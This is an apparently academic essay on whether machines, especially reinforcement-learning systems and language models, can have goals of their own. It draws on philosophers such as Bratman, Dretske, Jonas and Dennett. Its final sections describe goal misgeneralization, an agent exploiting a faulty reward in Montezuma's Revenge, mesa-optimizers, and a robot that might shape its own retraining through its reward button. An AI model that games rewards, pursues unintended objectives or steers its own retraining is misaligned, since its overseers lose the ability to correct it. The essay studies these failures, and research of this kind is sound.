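*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, disputes that intentions work this way even in people. It defines planning as simulating the outcomes of future decisions with a model of the environment. In experiments where one choice affects which options come later, people's first choices depend on how likely each later option is and how large its reward is. They therefore seem to compare ends and means in the same calculation, whereas on Bratman's account people settle on an end and then turn to the means. The experiments are good evidence that people think about means before deciding. But the cellist decided to take lessons before she had a teacher or a bus route, and someone with limited time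 has to settle some questions before others. The abstract says a simulation can include details as fine as the angle of the arm in picking up a drink, but people arrange to meet a friend for a drink next Thursday without settling such details.

### How a state comes to mean something

Bratman's marks don't explain how an inner state comes to be about cellos or anything else. The American philosopher Fred Dretske asked how the meaning of a state, as distinct from its physical make-up, could affect behaviour. A soprano can shatter a glass by singing a word at the right pitch, but the word's meaning has no effect on the glass.

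Dretske's answer was learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives his conditions for an output to be an action:

1. An inner state of the system correlates with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

A bird's visual system might enter a certain state when there are red pellets in front of it. The bird pecks at one, finds it good to eat, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. If the state had correlated with gravel, the bird would not have learned to peck in response to it, so what the state indicates helps explain why it now controls pecking. Dretske held that in such a case the state acquires the function of indicating red pellets, and so represents them. If a red bead later triggers the state, the state has failed at its function, and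 the bird has made a mistake. This gives a reply to Keshet's argument that a thermometer's reading means something only to its users. The bird's own learning sets the standard by which its state is wrong, and a network that learns could have such a standard too.

Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning when evolution or design could also produce it. Butlin replies that otherwise thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits this answer is unsatisfying. A newborn foal searches for its mother's udder before it has had much chance to learn, and its goal seems to be milk.

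### Having a function and having a goal

Butlin's main objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. The 2012 network AlexNet sorts pictures into a thousand categories. After training, some pattern inside it correlates with pictures of pandas and causes it to output "panda", and training established this connection because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets the conditions, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. Butlin compares it with a heart, which has the function of pumping blood but no goal. A feature of a system has a function if natural selection or learning from feedback has preserved it because of its effects. A goal, by contrast, belongs to a whole system and explains the sequences of outputs that the system produces.

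He traces the difference to feedback. AlexNet learned by *supervised learning*, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input and the system's outputs do not affect the next input. In reinforcement learning, an action changes the next situation, and the feedback is a reward that may depend on actions several steps earlier.

Suppose a mouse comes to a fork. The left passage contains a crumb worth 1 and then ends. The right passage is empty but leads to a door, with cheese worth 10 behind it. In Q-learning, one of Butlin's examples, the system keeps an estimate Q of the total reward to expect from each action in each situation. After every action it moves the estimate by some fraction of

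R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, Q(s, a) is the estimate for the action just taken, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ discounts later rewards. If γ is 0.9, the fraction is one half and all estimates start at zero, three trips down the right passage give these results.

| Trip | Estimate for turning right | Estimate for opening the door |
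|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

The estimate for turning left can never exceed 1, so after two trips the mouse already estimates that turning right is better. Turning right has never earned anything directly; its estimate rose because of what it leads to.

Butlin calls this *sensitivity to instrumental value*. He proposes that a system is an agent, and has goals, if and only if it produces outputs selectively because of a learning process with this sensitivity. A program that calculates the best route from a map its programmer supplied doesn't qualify, because it learned nothing. The maze network qualifies, even after training has stopped, because its moves still result from that kind of learning. Butlin doesn't intend this as an account of what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

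The maze network's training history doesn't make its goal obvious, because the cheese was always in the corner. One could argue that the cheese is the goal, since only the cheese triggered the reward, and that every trip to an empty corner is therefore a failure. This is a reasonable way to judge the mouse's performance, but it predicts poorly where the mouse will go.

### A model trained on text and then by reward

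Butlin concludes that language models trained only on text are not agents. During that training, the model predicts a word and then receives the actual next word, whatever it predicted. Because its outputs don't affect its later inputs, it can't learn to choose outputs for such effects. When someone later uses the model to write a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of the next input, but training didn't prepare it to choose words for their effect on later inputs.

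Developers then usually train the model by reward. On Butlin's criterion, whether this makes it an agent depends on what counts as an output. If each word is an output, the early words change the input for the later ones, and the reward for the whole reply can reinforce an early word for the later words it made possible. If the whole reply is one output, the training resembles a choice among slot machines, where each pull pays something but doesn't change the machines. Butlin doesn't generally count systems that solve such problems as agents. He also treats whole sentences as the outputs of a translation program, which suggests that a chatbot rewarded for one reply at a time might not count as an agent.

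The answer is clearer when a model learns by writing and running software. Running a test isn't rewarded in itself, but the model can use the error message to repair the program, and the repaired program is rewarded. The model thus learns to act on its surroundings to get useful input, so it meets Butlin's criterion on either way of counting. Much of what it writes may still result from its earlier training on text.

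But a learning history doesn't obviously cover the goal in a new request. If a user asks the model to write a program that nobody has thought of before, no reward has ever reinforced that goal. Likewise, nothing had rewarded the cellist for playing the cello when she decided to learn. The philosopher Ruth Millikan dealt with a similar problem about chameleons. A chameleon may turn a shade that no chameleon has turned before, but the shade still has the function of matching the background, because natural selection favoured the mechanism that produces it. Training could similarly favour a mechanism that adopts goals from requests, and each new goal would inherit its function from that mechanism.

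Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems which search forward through a model of their environment can be said to act for reasons. The mouse at the fork would be such a system if it had learned where each passage leads and worked out what would follow from each turn. If it saw someone brick up the door, it would turn left the next time. A mouse with only its Q-learning estimates would keep turning right until several wasted trips had lowered them. The searching mouse acts on the fact that the right passage leads to cheese, much as the cellist acts on her belief that she needs an instrument.

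Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks that this isn't yet acting for reasons in the usual philosophical sense. The parts of a person's brain that control movement also calculate the outcomes of possible movements, but the person may be unaware of these calculations, and they are not her reasons. Dung requires the reasons to belong to the system. He suggests that it is enough for the system to have beliefs and be able to reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them. He is wise to leave open whether this is necessary, since the dog seems to dig for a reason although it probably can't reflect on it.

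A language model can at least write down the results of a forward search, such as "if I delete this file, the tests will fail". It can also criticise its reasons in writing. Whether the written reasons produce its actions depends on its inner workings, which researchers investigate by probing (training a second program to read information from a network's internal states).

### Whether language models are disposed to act

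Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they are disposed to act. They think there is strong evidence that the models represent the world. Training keeps settings that reduce error, much as evolution keeps traits that aid reproduction, and they consider this close enough to natural selection to give a model's inner states functions. They don't think it matters that evolution works on random variation while gradient descent moves directly towards lower loss.

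They are less sure about action. They argue that producing only text doesn't rule out having beliefs and desires, since a person who could act only through text would still have them. They also cite bargaining experiments in which a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 made higher offers after playing the part of someone who receives an offer. This suggests some grasp of the other player's position, although a model that imitated people's accounts of such games might do the same. Agents that write software are better evidence, because they keep working towards a result through many steps and setbacks.

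Goldstein and Levinstein think these models' sensitivity to prompts may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to them. They sketch two replies. Perhaps each session creates a separate agent, so the agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another agent wrote yesterday. Or perhaps a single stable desire, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different outputs.

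The idea of separate agents is more promising. A goal can play its role without lasting more than an hour, and it can guide many actions in that time. A desire to please the user would fit almost anything a model did, so researchers would need to find a state that played this role and show that changing it changed the behaviour across many tasks. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question is open, but they think it will be easier to answer for those who define beliefs and desires by inner states, because researchers can inspect a language model's internal workings completely.

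### Agency in degrees

Dung avoids giving a single verdict by scoring systems on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What counts towards it |
|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations, and, at a higher level, choosing actions by the value of their outcomes |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge |
| Efficacy | Changing the world without someone else's help |
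| Planning | Choosing steps for what they make possible later, over longer periods |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons |

On Dung's account, a chatbot without tools has no efficacy, because it only produces text that a person may act on, and it scores low on autonomy, because it responds only when prompted. Giving the same model access to a computer would raise its efficacy without changing its parameters. The account is useful for comparing what systems can do, but this example also shows that some of its dimensions have little to do with having ends. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency on his account. Such a person may have as many ends as anyone else but can do little to achieve them.

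### A duplicate without a history

Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, rearranging its matter into an exact copy of him. Suppose the lightning produced a copy of the cellist instead. The copy walks out of the swamp, goes to the Tuesday lesson, and complains about her intonation. She has never learned anything, so on Butlin's account she has no goals. In a footnote, he accepts that such a copy would not immediately be an agent.

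That is hard to believe of someone who is reaching for a bow, though it is more plausible for some of her goals than for others. One might doubt that she wants to play *Bach*, since she has never had any connection with him, direct or indirect, but it is much harder to doubt that she wants to pick up the bow in front of her. History may therefore help determine what some of her states are about without being necessary for her to have goals at all.

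The same question arises more realistically for machines. Engineers can use supervised learning to train a second network to copy the behaviour of a reinforcement-learning system. Butlin holds that the copy is not an agent, because its training was insensitive to the effects of its outputs. The copy may well work differently inside, for instance by following memorised responses where the original searches ahead. In that case their inner states play different roles, which is a good reason to treat the two systems differently. But suppose a random-number generator happened to produce a network with exactly the same parameters as the original. An engineer who wanted to predict or change what the two networks would do could ignore where they came from. Their histories would matter only for explaining why they have those parameters, and perhaps for determining what counts as a malfunction.

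### Playing the role and seeing a point

If history is not essential, a defender of the inner-state view has to rely on the states' role. There is then a strong case that the program that searches for good chess moves has a goal. It represents outcomes, ranks them, and acts on the ranking, which is roughly what Hubinger and colleagues mean by a mesa-optimizer. The table plays the same moves without doing these things.

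But ranking wins above losses isn't obviously the same as taking winning to be worth pursuing. The cellist's desire to play also responds to her thoughts about whether playing matters and competes with her concern for her father, and she may give it up. Nothing an ordinary chess program finds in its search can lower the value it assigns to winning.

A defender can treat these connections as part of the role. On this view, the chess program has a goal in the way a simple animal might, and a machine that could weigh its goals against one another and drop some of them would be closer to the cellist. Someone might object that a machine could have all of these connections and still see no point in anything, but they would then need to explain what is missing. The usual candidate is consciousness. Dung's account does not rely on it, though he leaves open whether acting for reasons requires it.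 Without an explanation of what is missing, the objection would apply equally to a stranger who gave up her lessons to sit with her father, since other people can observe only what her concern for him leads her to do.

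## Whether an assigned objective can be the system's own

Suppose a machine had an internal state that represented an outcome, guided its behaviour and competed with other goals, and so met every requirement of those who think having an end depends on inner states. Someone could still object that the goal isn't the machine's own, because its makers put it there to get something they wanted. A knot tied in a handkerchief as a reminder to buy milk likewise has a purpose only because someone gave it one.

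The objection can rest on the claim that an end given by someone else cannot become one's own, or on the claim that only something with a stake in its own survival can have ends. These claims are easy to confuse because nearly every machine so far has had makers and no need to keep itself alive. They would have different implications for a machine that built and repaired itself.

### Serving a purpose and having one

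In the early 1950s the philosopher Hans Jonas accused the cyberneticists of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A corkscrew serves the purpose of a person who wants a glass of wine, but it has no purpose of its own. Jonas thought the same was true of the target-seeking torpedo in the 1943 paper, however well it steered.

In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) reconstructs Jonas's argument from the case of a pilot steering a ship. The purpose is the pilot's, even if he relies on instruments to find his position and on machinery to turn the rudder. Nobody would say that he and the ship had merged into one purposive thing. If a device replaces him, reading the instruments and turning the rudder, the feedback account implies that the ship and the device together have a purpose. Jonas denies this, because steering was only the pilot's means of getting somewhere, and he wanted to get there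 for some further reason, which the device lacks.

Jonas allows that when the pilot is merely following orders, he acts as a robot and his own intentions can be left out of the explanation. But the commander's purpose still needs explaining, and so does the purpose of whoever commands the commander, until one reaches somebody's "ultimate concerns".

The example shows that a feedback loop can steer as a pilot does without having his reasons. It doesn't show what it is to have reasons, or that no device could have them. The remark about orders also seems wrong about pilots. People usually obey orders because they trust the commander, want to keep their posts or believe in the war, and they might refuse if none of these were true.

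For Jonas, ultimate concerns come from being alive. Unlike a stone, an animal has to keep replacing its own matter to go on existing. It therefore depends on its surroundings while remaining distinct from them, a condition he calls "needful freedom". "'To be' is the organism's intrinsic goal," he writes. According to Sachs's *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), Jonas's main complaint is that cybernetics has no concept of need, concern or interest. When a torpedo misses its ship, the failure matters to the navy, but the torpedo has no unmet need like the hunger of a fox that misses a rabbit.

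### Kant's tree and watch

Kant drew an earlier version of Jonas's contrast in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). He thought that organisms and artefacts both have an order that the powers of matter alone seem unable to explain. But one wheel of a watch moves another without producing it, and a watch doesn't replace a wheel it has lost. A tree produces its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. Kant called a thing a *natural purpose* if its parts are means and ends for one another in this way. In Nahas's terms, the watch has an extrinsic purpose, which comes from its maker or user, and the tree has an intrinsic one.

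Kant held that people have to think about organisms this way, but he denied that doing so gave them knowledge of purposes in nature. A natural purpose also doesn't have to pursue anything. An oak is a natural purpose, but it sets itself no ends, which Kant thought only rational beings could do. Sustaining itself is therefore not enough to make a thing capable of acting.

### Three conditions for agency

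*Defining Agency* (2009), by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, proposes three conditions for agency, which Popa (2021) quotes in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The first, *individuality*, is that the system is distinct from its environment. The second, *asymmetry*, is that the system does something by itself in that environment. A gull riding the wind tilts its wings, whereas a plastic bag is just carried along. The third, *normativity*, is that the system acts according to some goal or norm, so that it can succeed or fail. A tremor caused by illness doesn't meet this condition because, although it comes from the patient's own body, it isn't an attempt at anything.

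| Condition | A bacterium that swims towards sugar | A thermostat | The maze program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | It builds the membrane that separates it from the water | The manufacturer decides where the device ends | Researchers decide whether to count the mouse, the network or the whole computer |
| Asymmetry | It changes how it swims as the sugar gets stronger or weaker | It switches the heating | It picks the mouse's moves |
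| Normativity | It starves if it finds no food | The householder sets the dial | The designers chose the reward, and nobody chose the corner |

Barandiaran and his colleagues require the system to distinguish itself from its surroundings and to get its norms from the need to keep itself going. On that reading, only the bacterium qualifies. Popa reads the conditions more generously and grants some AI systems a minimal kind of agency, although the norms they follow come from people.

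The source of a norm matters because the norm determines what counts as failure. Jonas points out that the patient whose hand swings as he lifts a glass has failed because he wanted to drink. The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem, whom Nahas discusses alongside Jonas, thought illness exists because people feel sick, not because doctors tell them they are. By contrast, a heating system that overshoots has failed only by the standard of whoever wanted the room at 20 degrees.

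The bacterium is harder to classify than this suggests. It will die without sugar, but a car will stop without petrol, and nobody thinks that stopping matters to the car. If starving matters to the bacterium, there must be some reason beyond the fact that it would stop functioning. One possible reason is that the bacterium built itself, but it is hard to see how that alone makes anything matter to it.

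### Borrowed purposes

Searle distinguished intrinsic intentionality, which other philosophers call original, from derived intentionality. A knot tied in a handkerchief as a reminder about milk is about milk only because someone gave it that meaning, whereas the person's memory of the milk is about milk without anyone assigning it that meaning. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, a paper from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, draws the same distinction for agency. It begins with the philosopher Susan Wolf's example of an android whose programmer controls it from moment to moment. The android is really a remote-controlled vehicle, so anyone angry at its pranks should be angry at the programmer.

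It then turns to Ted, a paranoid survivalist who rigs a gun with strings and pulleys to shoot whoever opens his door. Later he builds an armed robot that compares faces with a list of friends, and adds to the list anyone he talks to normally at the door. One day it kills a substitute postman. In either case Ted belongs in a secure hospital, and the machine belongs on the scrap heap. The argument that follows has four premises:

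1. An agent must have original agency.
2. Whatever people design and program has only derived agency.
3. Whatever has only derived agency does not have original agency.
4. People, directly or through other machines, design and program every machine.
5. So no machine can be an agent.

Training by reward makes no difference, on this argument, because the agency then derives from whoever gives the reward.

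The argument depends on its second premise, which the examples don't support. The arm of Wolf's android stops in mid-air if its operator changes her mind, but Ted's robot goes on shooting even if he changes his mind while he is away in town. Ted is to blame for the shooting, but the robot may still have ends, since a thing can have ends without being open to blame. If Ted had trained a dog to attack strangers, the dog would have wanted to bite the postman, but a court would still hold Ted responsible, and might order the dog destroyed to prevent further injuries.

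Dennett attacked Searle's distinction in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987). He imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and arranges to hibernate until then in a capsule. To protect the capsule for four hundred years, she builds a robot around it that can find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots while she sleeps. The robot will have to work out many of its goals for itself, but Searle's distinction implies that these are all derived from hers. Biologists can similarly describe human bodies as survival machines that natural selection built around genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's purposes are derived because of where they came from, then ours are too.

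The comparison is partly right. Neither the robot nor a person chose the process that gave it its first inclinations, and both can depart from what that process favoured. People use contraceptives even though natural selection favoured those who left descendants, and the mouse went to the corner even though its training favoured reaching the cheese.

The comparison fails in another respect, because a purpose can be derived only from someone who has one, as the sleeper does. Genes have no purposes, and selection is only the process by which some inherited variants leave more copies than others, so we cannot have derived our purposes from either. Nahas makes a related criticism of the biologist Colin Pittendrigh, who wrote that the genome was a program and "Darwin's Demon was the programmer". A program gets its purpose from a programmer, so the metaphor gives organisms only the extrinsic kind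 of purpose that artefacts have. Popa also holds that a trait only looks designed, while people really do design AI systems.

This protects human purposes from Dennett's argument, but it doesn't show that the robot has none of its own. That would also require showing that an end that began as one agent's can't become another's. Sheepdogs suggest that it can. Shepherds bred them to gather sheep, so in this case agents with ends did direct the selection. Yet a young collie will circle ducks or children when no shepherd is around, and it would be perverse to say that only shepherds want the ducks in a group. Similarly, if historians discovered that an ancient ruler had bred the cellist's ancestors for their love of music, her wish to play would still be her own.

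### Popa on whose goals they are

Popa accepts that an AI system can pursue goals without supervision, but holds that the goals belong to the people who research, design and approve it. The main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. When the evidence is ambiguous, the program overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the user accordingly. According to Popa, it errs in that direction because its designers wanted people in distress to get help, and the workings of the software alone can't explain the tendency.

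Popa holds that the goals a system sets for itself are sub-goals that serve the one its designers gave it. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026), a theoretical article, describes recent AI agents as able to revise "their own goals". Popa's distinction is a reason for caution about such descriptions. A coding agent that abandons one way of repairing a program and tries another has changed its sub-goal, but only to complete the same task.

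The account helps decide who is responsible. Popa considers a toy robot that learns to entertain a child by running around the flat, and one day runs into the child. The learned behaviour may be too complicated for anyone to trace step by step, but one can still ask what the toy was for and which other values, such as safety, its designers should have protected.

Popa's account is less convincing about ownership. Popa thinks that if scientists made artificial organisms that could breed, because this was cheaper than making each generation afresh, the research project's goals would explain why the organisms had offspring. That might be the right explanation of why the organisms exist and can breed. But a couple may have a second child to give the first company, and the second child's wish for an ice cream is still her own. The maze program raises another difficulty, since heading for the corner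 isn't a sub-goal of anything its designers wanted. Popa can call this a design failure, which is enough to decide who should fix it, but then we can no longer tell from the designers' goal what the mouse is heading for.

### Rovers and an employee

*Machine Intentions* (Berkich 2018) defends the possibility of machine intentions against a 1981 argument by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. She argued that to form an intention is to think, with endorsement, "I shall do A". This requires a capacity to think of oneself as oneself, which she held that no amount of information processing could produce. Berkich replies that this asks too much even of people. A caveman fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger might not escape if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it. On Davidson's account, it is enough that he wants to escape, believes that climbing will let him, and is caused to climb,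 in the right way, by that desire and belief. Baker later accepted that a dog can reason from its own point of view without having a concept of itself.

Berkich also disputes the idea that a programmed machine can only carry out what its programmer put in. He describes a clockwork car that is steered by the notches on a plastic disk, so whoever cuts the notches decides every turn. But if the car had a sensor and recut its own disk whenever it met an obstacle, its turns would depend on facts that its maker never knew. Similarly, mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, and the rovers mapped the ground and picked routes around the rocks and slopes. Berkich calls this intention formation of the crudest sort, and he concedes that it takes further argument to show that computation can produce beliefs and desires.

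The rovers' routes were their own in the sense that nobody else had picked them, but other people had chosen the destinations. How an assigned goal could become the agent's own is easier to see in the case of an employee.

Suppose a water company hires an engineer to reduce leaks. At first she does it for the salary and would be just as happy working on something else. A few years later, she looks for damp patches in the road on her Sunday walks. When the company drops its leakage target to save money, she argues against the decision, then takes a worse-paid job with a firm that still has one. The aim her employer assigned her has become her own, and she keeps it after the employer has given it up.

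People, at least, can therefore make an end their own when someone else gives it to them. The engineer already had ends when the company hired her, and she adopted the new one because of them. Perhaps she had always hated waste. A network at the start of its training has no earlier ends that could lead it to adopt a new one, and this could be a reason to think machines are different. But a collie doesn't take up herding because it serves some earlier end, and people can't have adopted all their ends that way either.

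So the general claim fails, and the question has to be asked separately for each machine. One could investigate it by seeing what happens when whoever assigned the objective stops wanting it. If the engineer had lost interest in leaks on the day the company did, one would conclude that she had been working to please the company or keep her job. Similarly, a researcher could tell a coding agent that the user no longer needs the program. If the agent stops, any goal it has is better described as doing what users want. That could still be its own goal, as it might be for a devoted butler.

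If the agent carries on, the result is harder to interpret, because even a thermostat will hold a house at 20 degrees after the householder has moved out. The engineer also pursued her aim where nobody had asked her to, recognized when the company's own policy worked against it, and gave up part of her salary for it. A machine that did all of this would provide much better evidence that its objective was its own than one that simply failed to stop.

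### A stake in one's own survival

Jonas can say that ends arise only in beings whose existence depends on what they do, even if not every end serves survival. A hunger striker risks her life for a cause, and a honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal.

It is less clear why having an end should depend on having needs. Suppose doctors gave the cellist a body that never needed food and never wore out. She would lose many of her reasons for doing things, but she could surely still want to play the Bach suites. Jonas could reply that she had kept this concern from when she had needs. But then the requirement is that she once had needs, and this raises the same doubts as requiring a learning history, which the lightning-made copy of her lacked.

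Part of Jonas's case rests on experience. He imagines an observer with no body who knows all the laws of physics. In an organism, this observer would find only particles that come together for a while and move on, and would have no reason to see it as a single living thing. People can recognize it as one because they are alive themselves. That may be a good reason to credit a fox with concerns, since a fox resembles a person in the relevant ways. But it gives no reason to deny concerns to something unlike us, because knowing from our own case that hunger can give a being ends doesn't show that nothing else can.

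Sachs argues that science can explain an organism's purposes without this appeal to experience. He relies on work by Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and others on what they call *closure of constraints*. A constraint is a structure that channels a process, as an artery channels blood. The heart pumps blood, which feeds the walls of the heart and the arteries, so each structure helps maintain the others. A thermostat's loop lacks this closure, because the heating warms the sensor but doesn't build or repair it. Growth alone isn't enough. Nahas reports the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon's example of a crystal, which grows in a supersaturated solution but tends to use up what its growth depends on, whereas an organism preserves its capacity to keep developing.

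Closure clearly distinguishes a fox from a torpedo, and it lets us explain what a need is without mentioning feelings. However, an oak also has closure, and it doesn't seem to act for the sake of anything. If closure isn't enough for having ends, then the fact that torpedoes lack it doesn't explain why they have none.

### A machine that keeps itself going

A robot vacuum cleaner needs to charge itself to clean but not to exist, even though it seems to be looking after itself when it returns to its dock with a low battery. If someone leaves it in a cupboard for a year, it will probably work again once it has been charged, whereas a dog left without food for that long would die.

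A synthetic system called SpudCell comes closer. Filosofía en la Red's *Otras formas de mente*, an essay on biological agency, describes it as a small bag of fat that feeds, grows, copies its genetic material and divides. The biologist Kate Adamala and her team have so far reported the work only in a preprint. They have to supply SpudCell's food, fats, enzymes and ribosomes (the structures that make proteins), and it doesn't produce its own energy.

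Suppose a later version could do all this for itself. Because it would have both makers and a stake in its survival, continuing to exist would be the cell's own goal on Jonas's criterion but the laboratory's goal on Popa's account. If the synthetic cell were chemically identical to a natural one, Popa would have to say that the two differed in whose goals they pursued, although no experiment on the cells could tell them apart. Jonas's answer seems better, at least for anyone who thinks the natural cell has a goal at all.

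Even so, a self-maintaining machine would not show that an assigned objective can be the machine's own. A robot might make its own spare parts, decay without power, and get electricity from its owners only when it delivers parcels. It would then deliver parcels to meet its need for power, just as the engineer first reduced leaks to earn her salary. Giving the robot a stake in its survival might even make delivering parcels less of an end for it, since it would have something else to work for.

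Testing whether ends depend on need would require varying need while holding everything else fixed. Engineers might build two robots that can plan, remember and weigh goals equally well, but make one responsible for keeping itself in existence and give the other a maintenance crew. If only the first returned to interrupted projects, made sacrifices for them and pursued them in unfamiliar places, that would be evidence that need helps to produce ends. If both did so, and researchers found the same kinds of inner states guiding them, a follower of Jonas could still say that nothing mattered to the second robot. However, no difference in how the two robots pursued their projects would support that claim.

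## What training with a reward produces

When we ask whether an assigned objective can become a machine's own, we assume that the machine pursues that objective. But the maze mouse went to a corner, even though its designers had rewarded it for reaching the cheese. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the reward, because of how a reward acts on a network during training.

### A reward update, step by step

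Suppose a mouse comes to a fork with cheese on the right and nothing on the left, and a single parameter θ controls which way it turns. It turns right with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

which is one half when θ is 0 and rises as θ rises. Training repeats a short cycle. The program draws a move at random according to p, and the reward function scores the result, here with 1 for cheese and 0 for no cheese. The algorithm then works out which change in θ would have made that move more likely, and shifts θ that way in proportion to the score. In the simplest version, with a step size of 1, it adds R · (1 − p) to θ after a right turn and subtracts R · p after a left turn, where R is the reward.

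| Trial | p before | Move | Reward | θ after | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Right | 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.62 | Right | 1 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.71 | Left | 0 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.71 | Right | 1 | 1.17 | 0.76 |

A real network has millions of parameters. Many algorithms also compare each run's reward with an estimate of the reward expected from it. The policy (the *actor*) picks the moves, and a second component, the *critic*, makes the estimate. Training then makes a run's moves more likely if its reward was above the estimate and less likely if it was below.

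The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. The maze network's input is the screen image, so it never receives the reward, and the update doesn't require any part of the network to represent the reward. The number also contains no information about why the mouse earned it. If the reward function gives 1 for touching the cheese, θ changes by exactly as much as if it had given 1 for reaching the right-hand wall.

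In the maze experiment, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, so reaching the cheese and reaching the corner earned the same reward. With the same starting parameters and the same random draws, rewarding either one would have produced a network with exactly the same final parameters. The two rewards differ only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

| Where the cheese is | Where the mouse goes | "Reach the cheese" pays | "Go to the top right" pays |
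|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | Top right | 1 | 1 |
| Top right | Somewhere else | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | Top right | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left | Bottom left | 1 | 0 |

The mouse's behaviour in the last two rows depends on what is easy to learn with the given network and algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour stand-ins for the intended objective that rely on simpler features, or that occur more often during a run than the reward does.

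### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues call the mouse's failure *goal misgeneralization*. The term applies when a system earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than what the designers rewarded. A mouse that bumped into walls in unfamiliar mazes would instead have failed because it had lost the ability to navigate.

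Goal misgeneralization also differs from the effect of a bad reward function. The maze mouse had a sound reward function and did badly by it. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent from a 2018 study that did well by a faulty one. The agent played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player crosses a ladder to fetch a key. Its learned reward function rewarded it for reaching the top rung, and it stood there indefinitely.

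In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a cartoon character runs past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the character generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

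To test whether the character was heading for the wall or simply running right, the researchers let it pass through the wall, and it did so all 114 times it got there. The critic, however, gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, and a coin's presence did not discernibly change them. The actor and the critic had learned from the same rewards but ended up with different stand-ins for the coin. Anyone who wants to know what the program as a whole was pursuing has to decide whether to go by the actor's behavior or the critic's estimates.

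A third experiment rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of a run trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, displayed at the top of the screen. The agent seemed to want keys for their own sake, although a habit of moving towards keys would explain its behaviour just as well.

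### Mesa-optimizers

Langosco and colleagues don't claim to show what happened inside their agents, but Hubinger and colleagues had described one possibility in 2019. They define an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies, because it searches through settings of a network's parameters. They call it the *base optimizer*, and the criterion it uses is the *base objective*. If the network it produces also runs a search, that network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion it uses is its *mesa-objective*. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta". Programmers write only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good results in training.

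In the paper's example, training rewards a network for reaching doors, and every door is red. A network that searches for routes to red things gets as much reward as one that searches for routes to doors. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, the network that searches for red things may plan an efficient route to the furniture.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger called the definition mechanistic and mentioned Dennett's intentional stance as one alternative. The definition is precise about what to look for, but search seems neither necessary nor sufficient for having a goal. An experienced cellist puts her finger in the right place without comparing alternatives, and she does it in order to play in tune. A spell-checker searches a dictionary for the word closest to the one on the page, but nobody thinks it cares about spelling. Hubinger and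 colleagues concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to push in one coherent direction, the behavior that worries them. It is also hard to say what counts as "explicitly" representing an objective in a network of several million parameters, or in a brain.

The definition's distinction still matters for predicting behavior. If the only route to the corner of a maze starts by going left, a mouse with a habit of going up and right will get stuck, while a mouse that searches for routes to the corner will take it.

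### Turner's argument about reward

A system trained to maximise a reward does not necessarily want reward, though textbooks can suggest this when they describe reinforcement learning, as they often do, as learning to maximise a reward. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) describes an influential hypothesis that maximising reward is enough to develop general intelligence. Even if that is true, the hypothesis is about what training can produce and leaves open what the trained system pursues.

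In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that systems trained with methods like the update above do not, in general, optimize reward. On his account, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose engineers press a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments its network is processing rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen a tendency to notice rubbish and put it in the bin. If the network hasn't been processing anything about the button, the updates can't strengthen an interest in it. If the robot cared about collecting rubbish and later worked out what the button does, it would have a reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to press buttons and it would collect less rubbish.

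That last step assumes a robot that already has a goal and can foresee its own retraining. A simpler robot might hit the button by accident, and the update would then make it more likely to press it again. Turner accepts this and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict the effects of pressing it.

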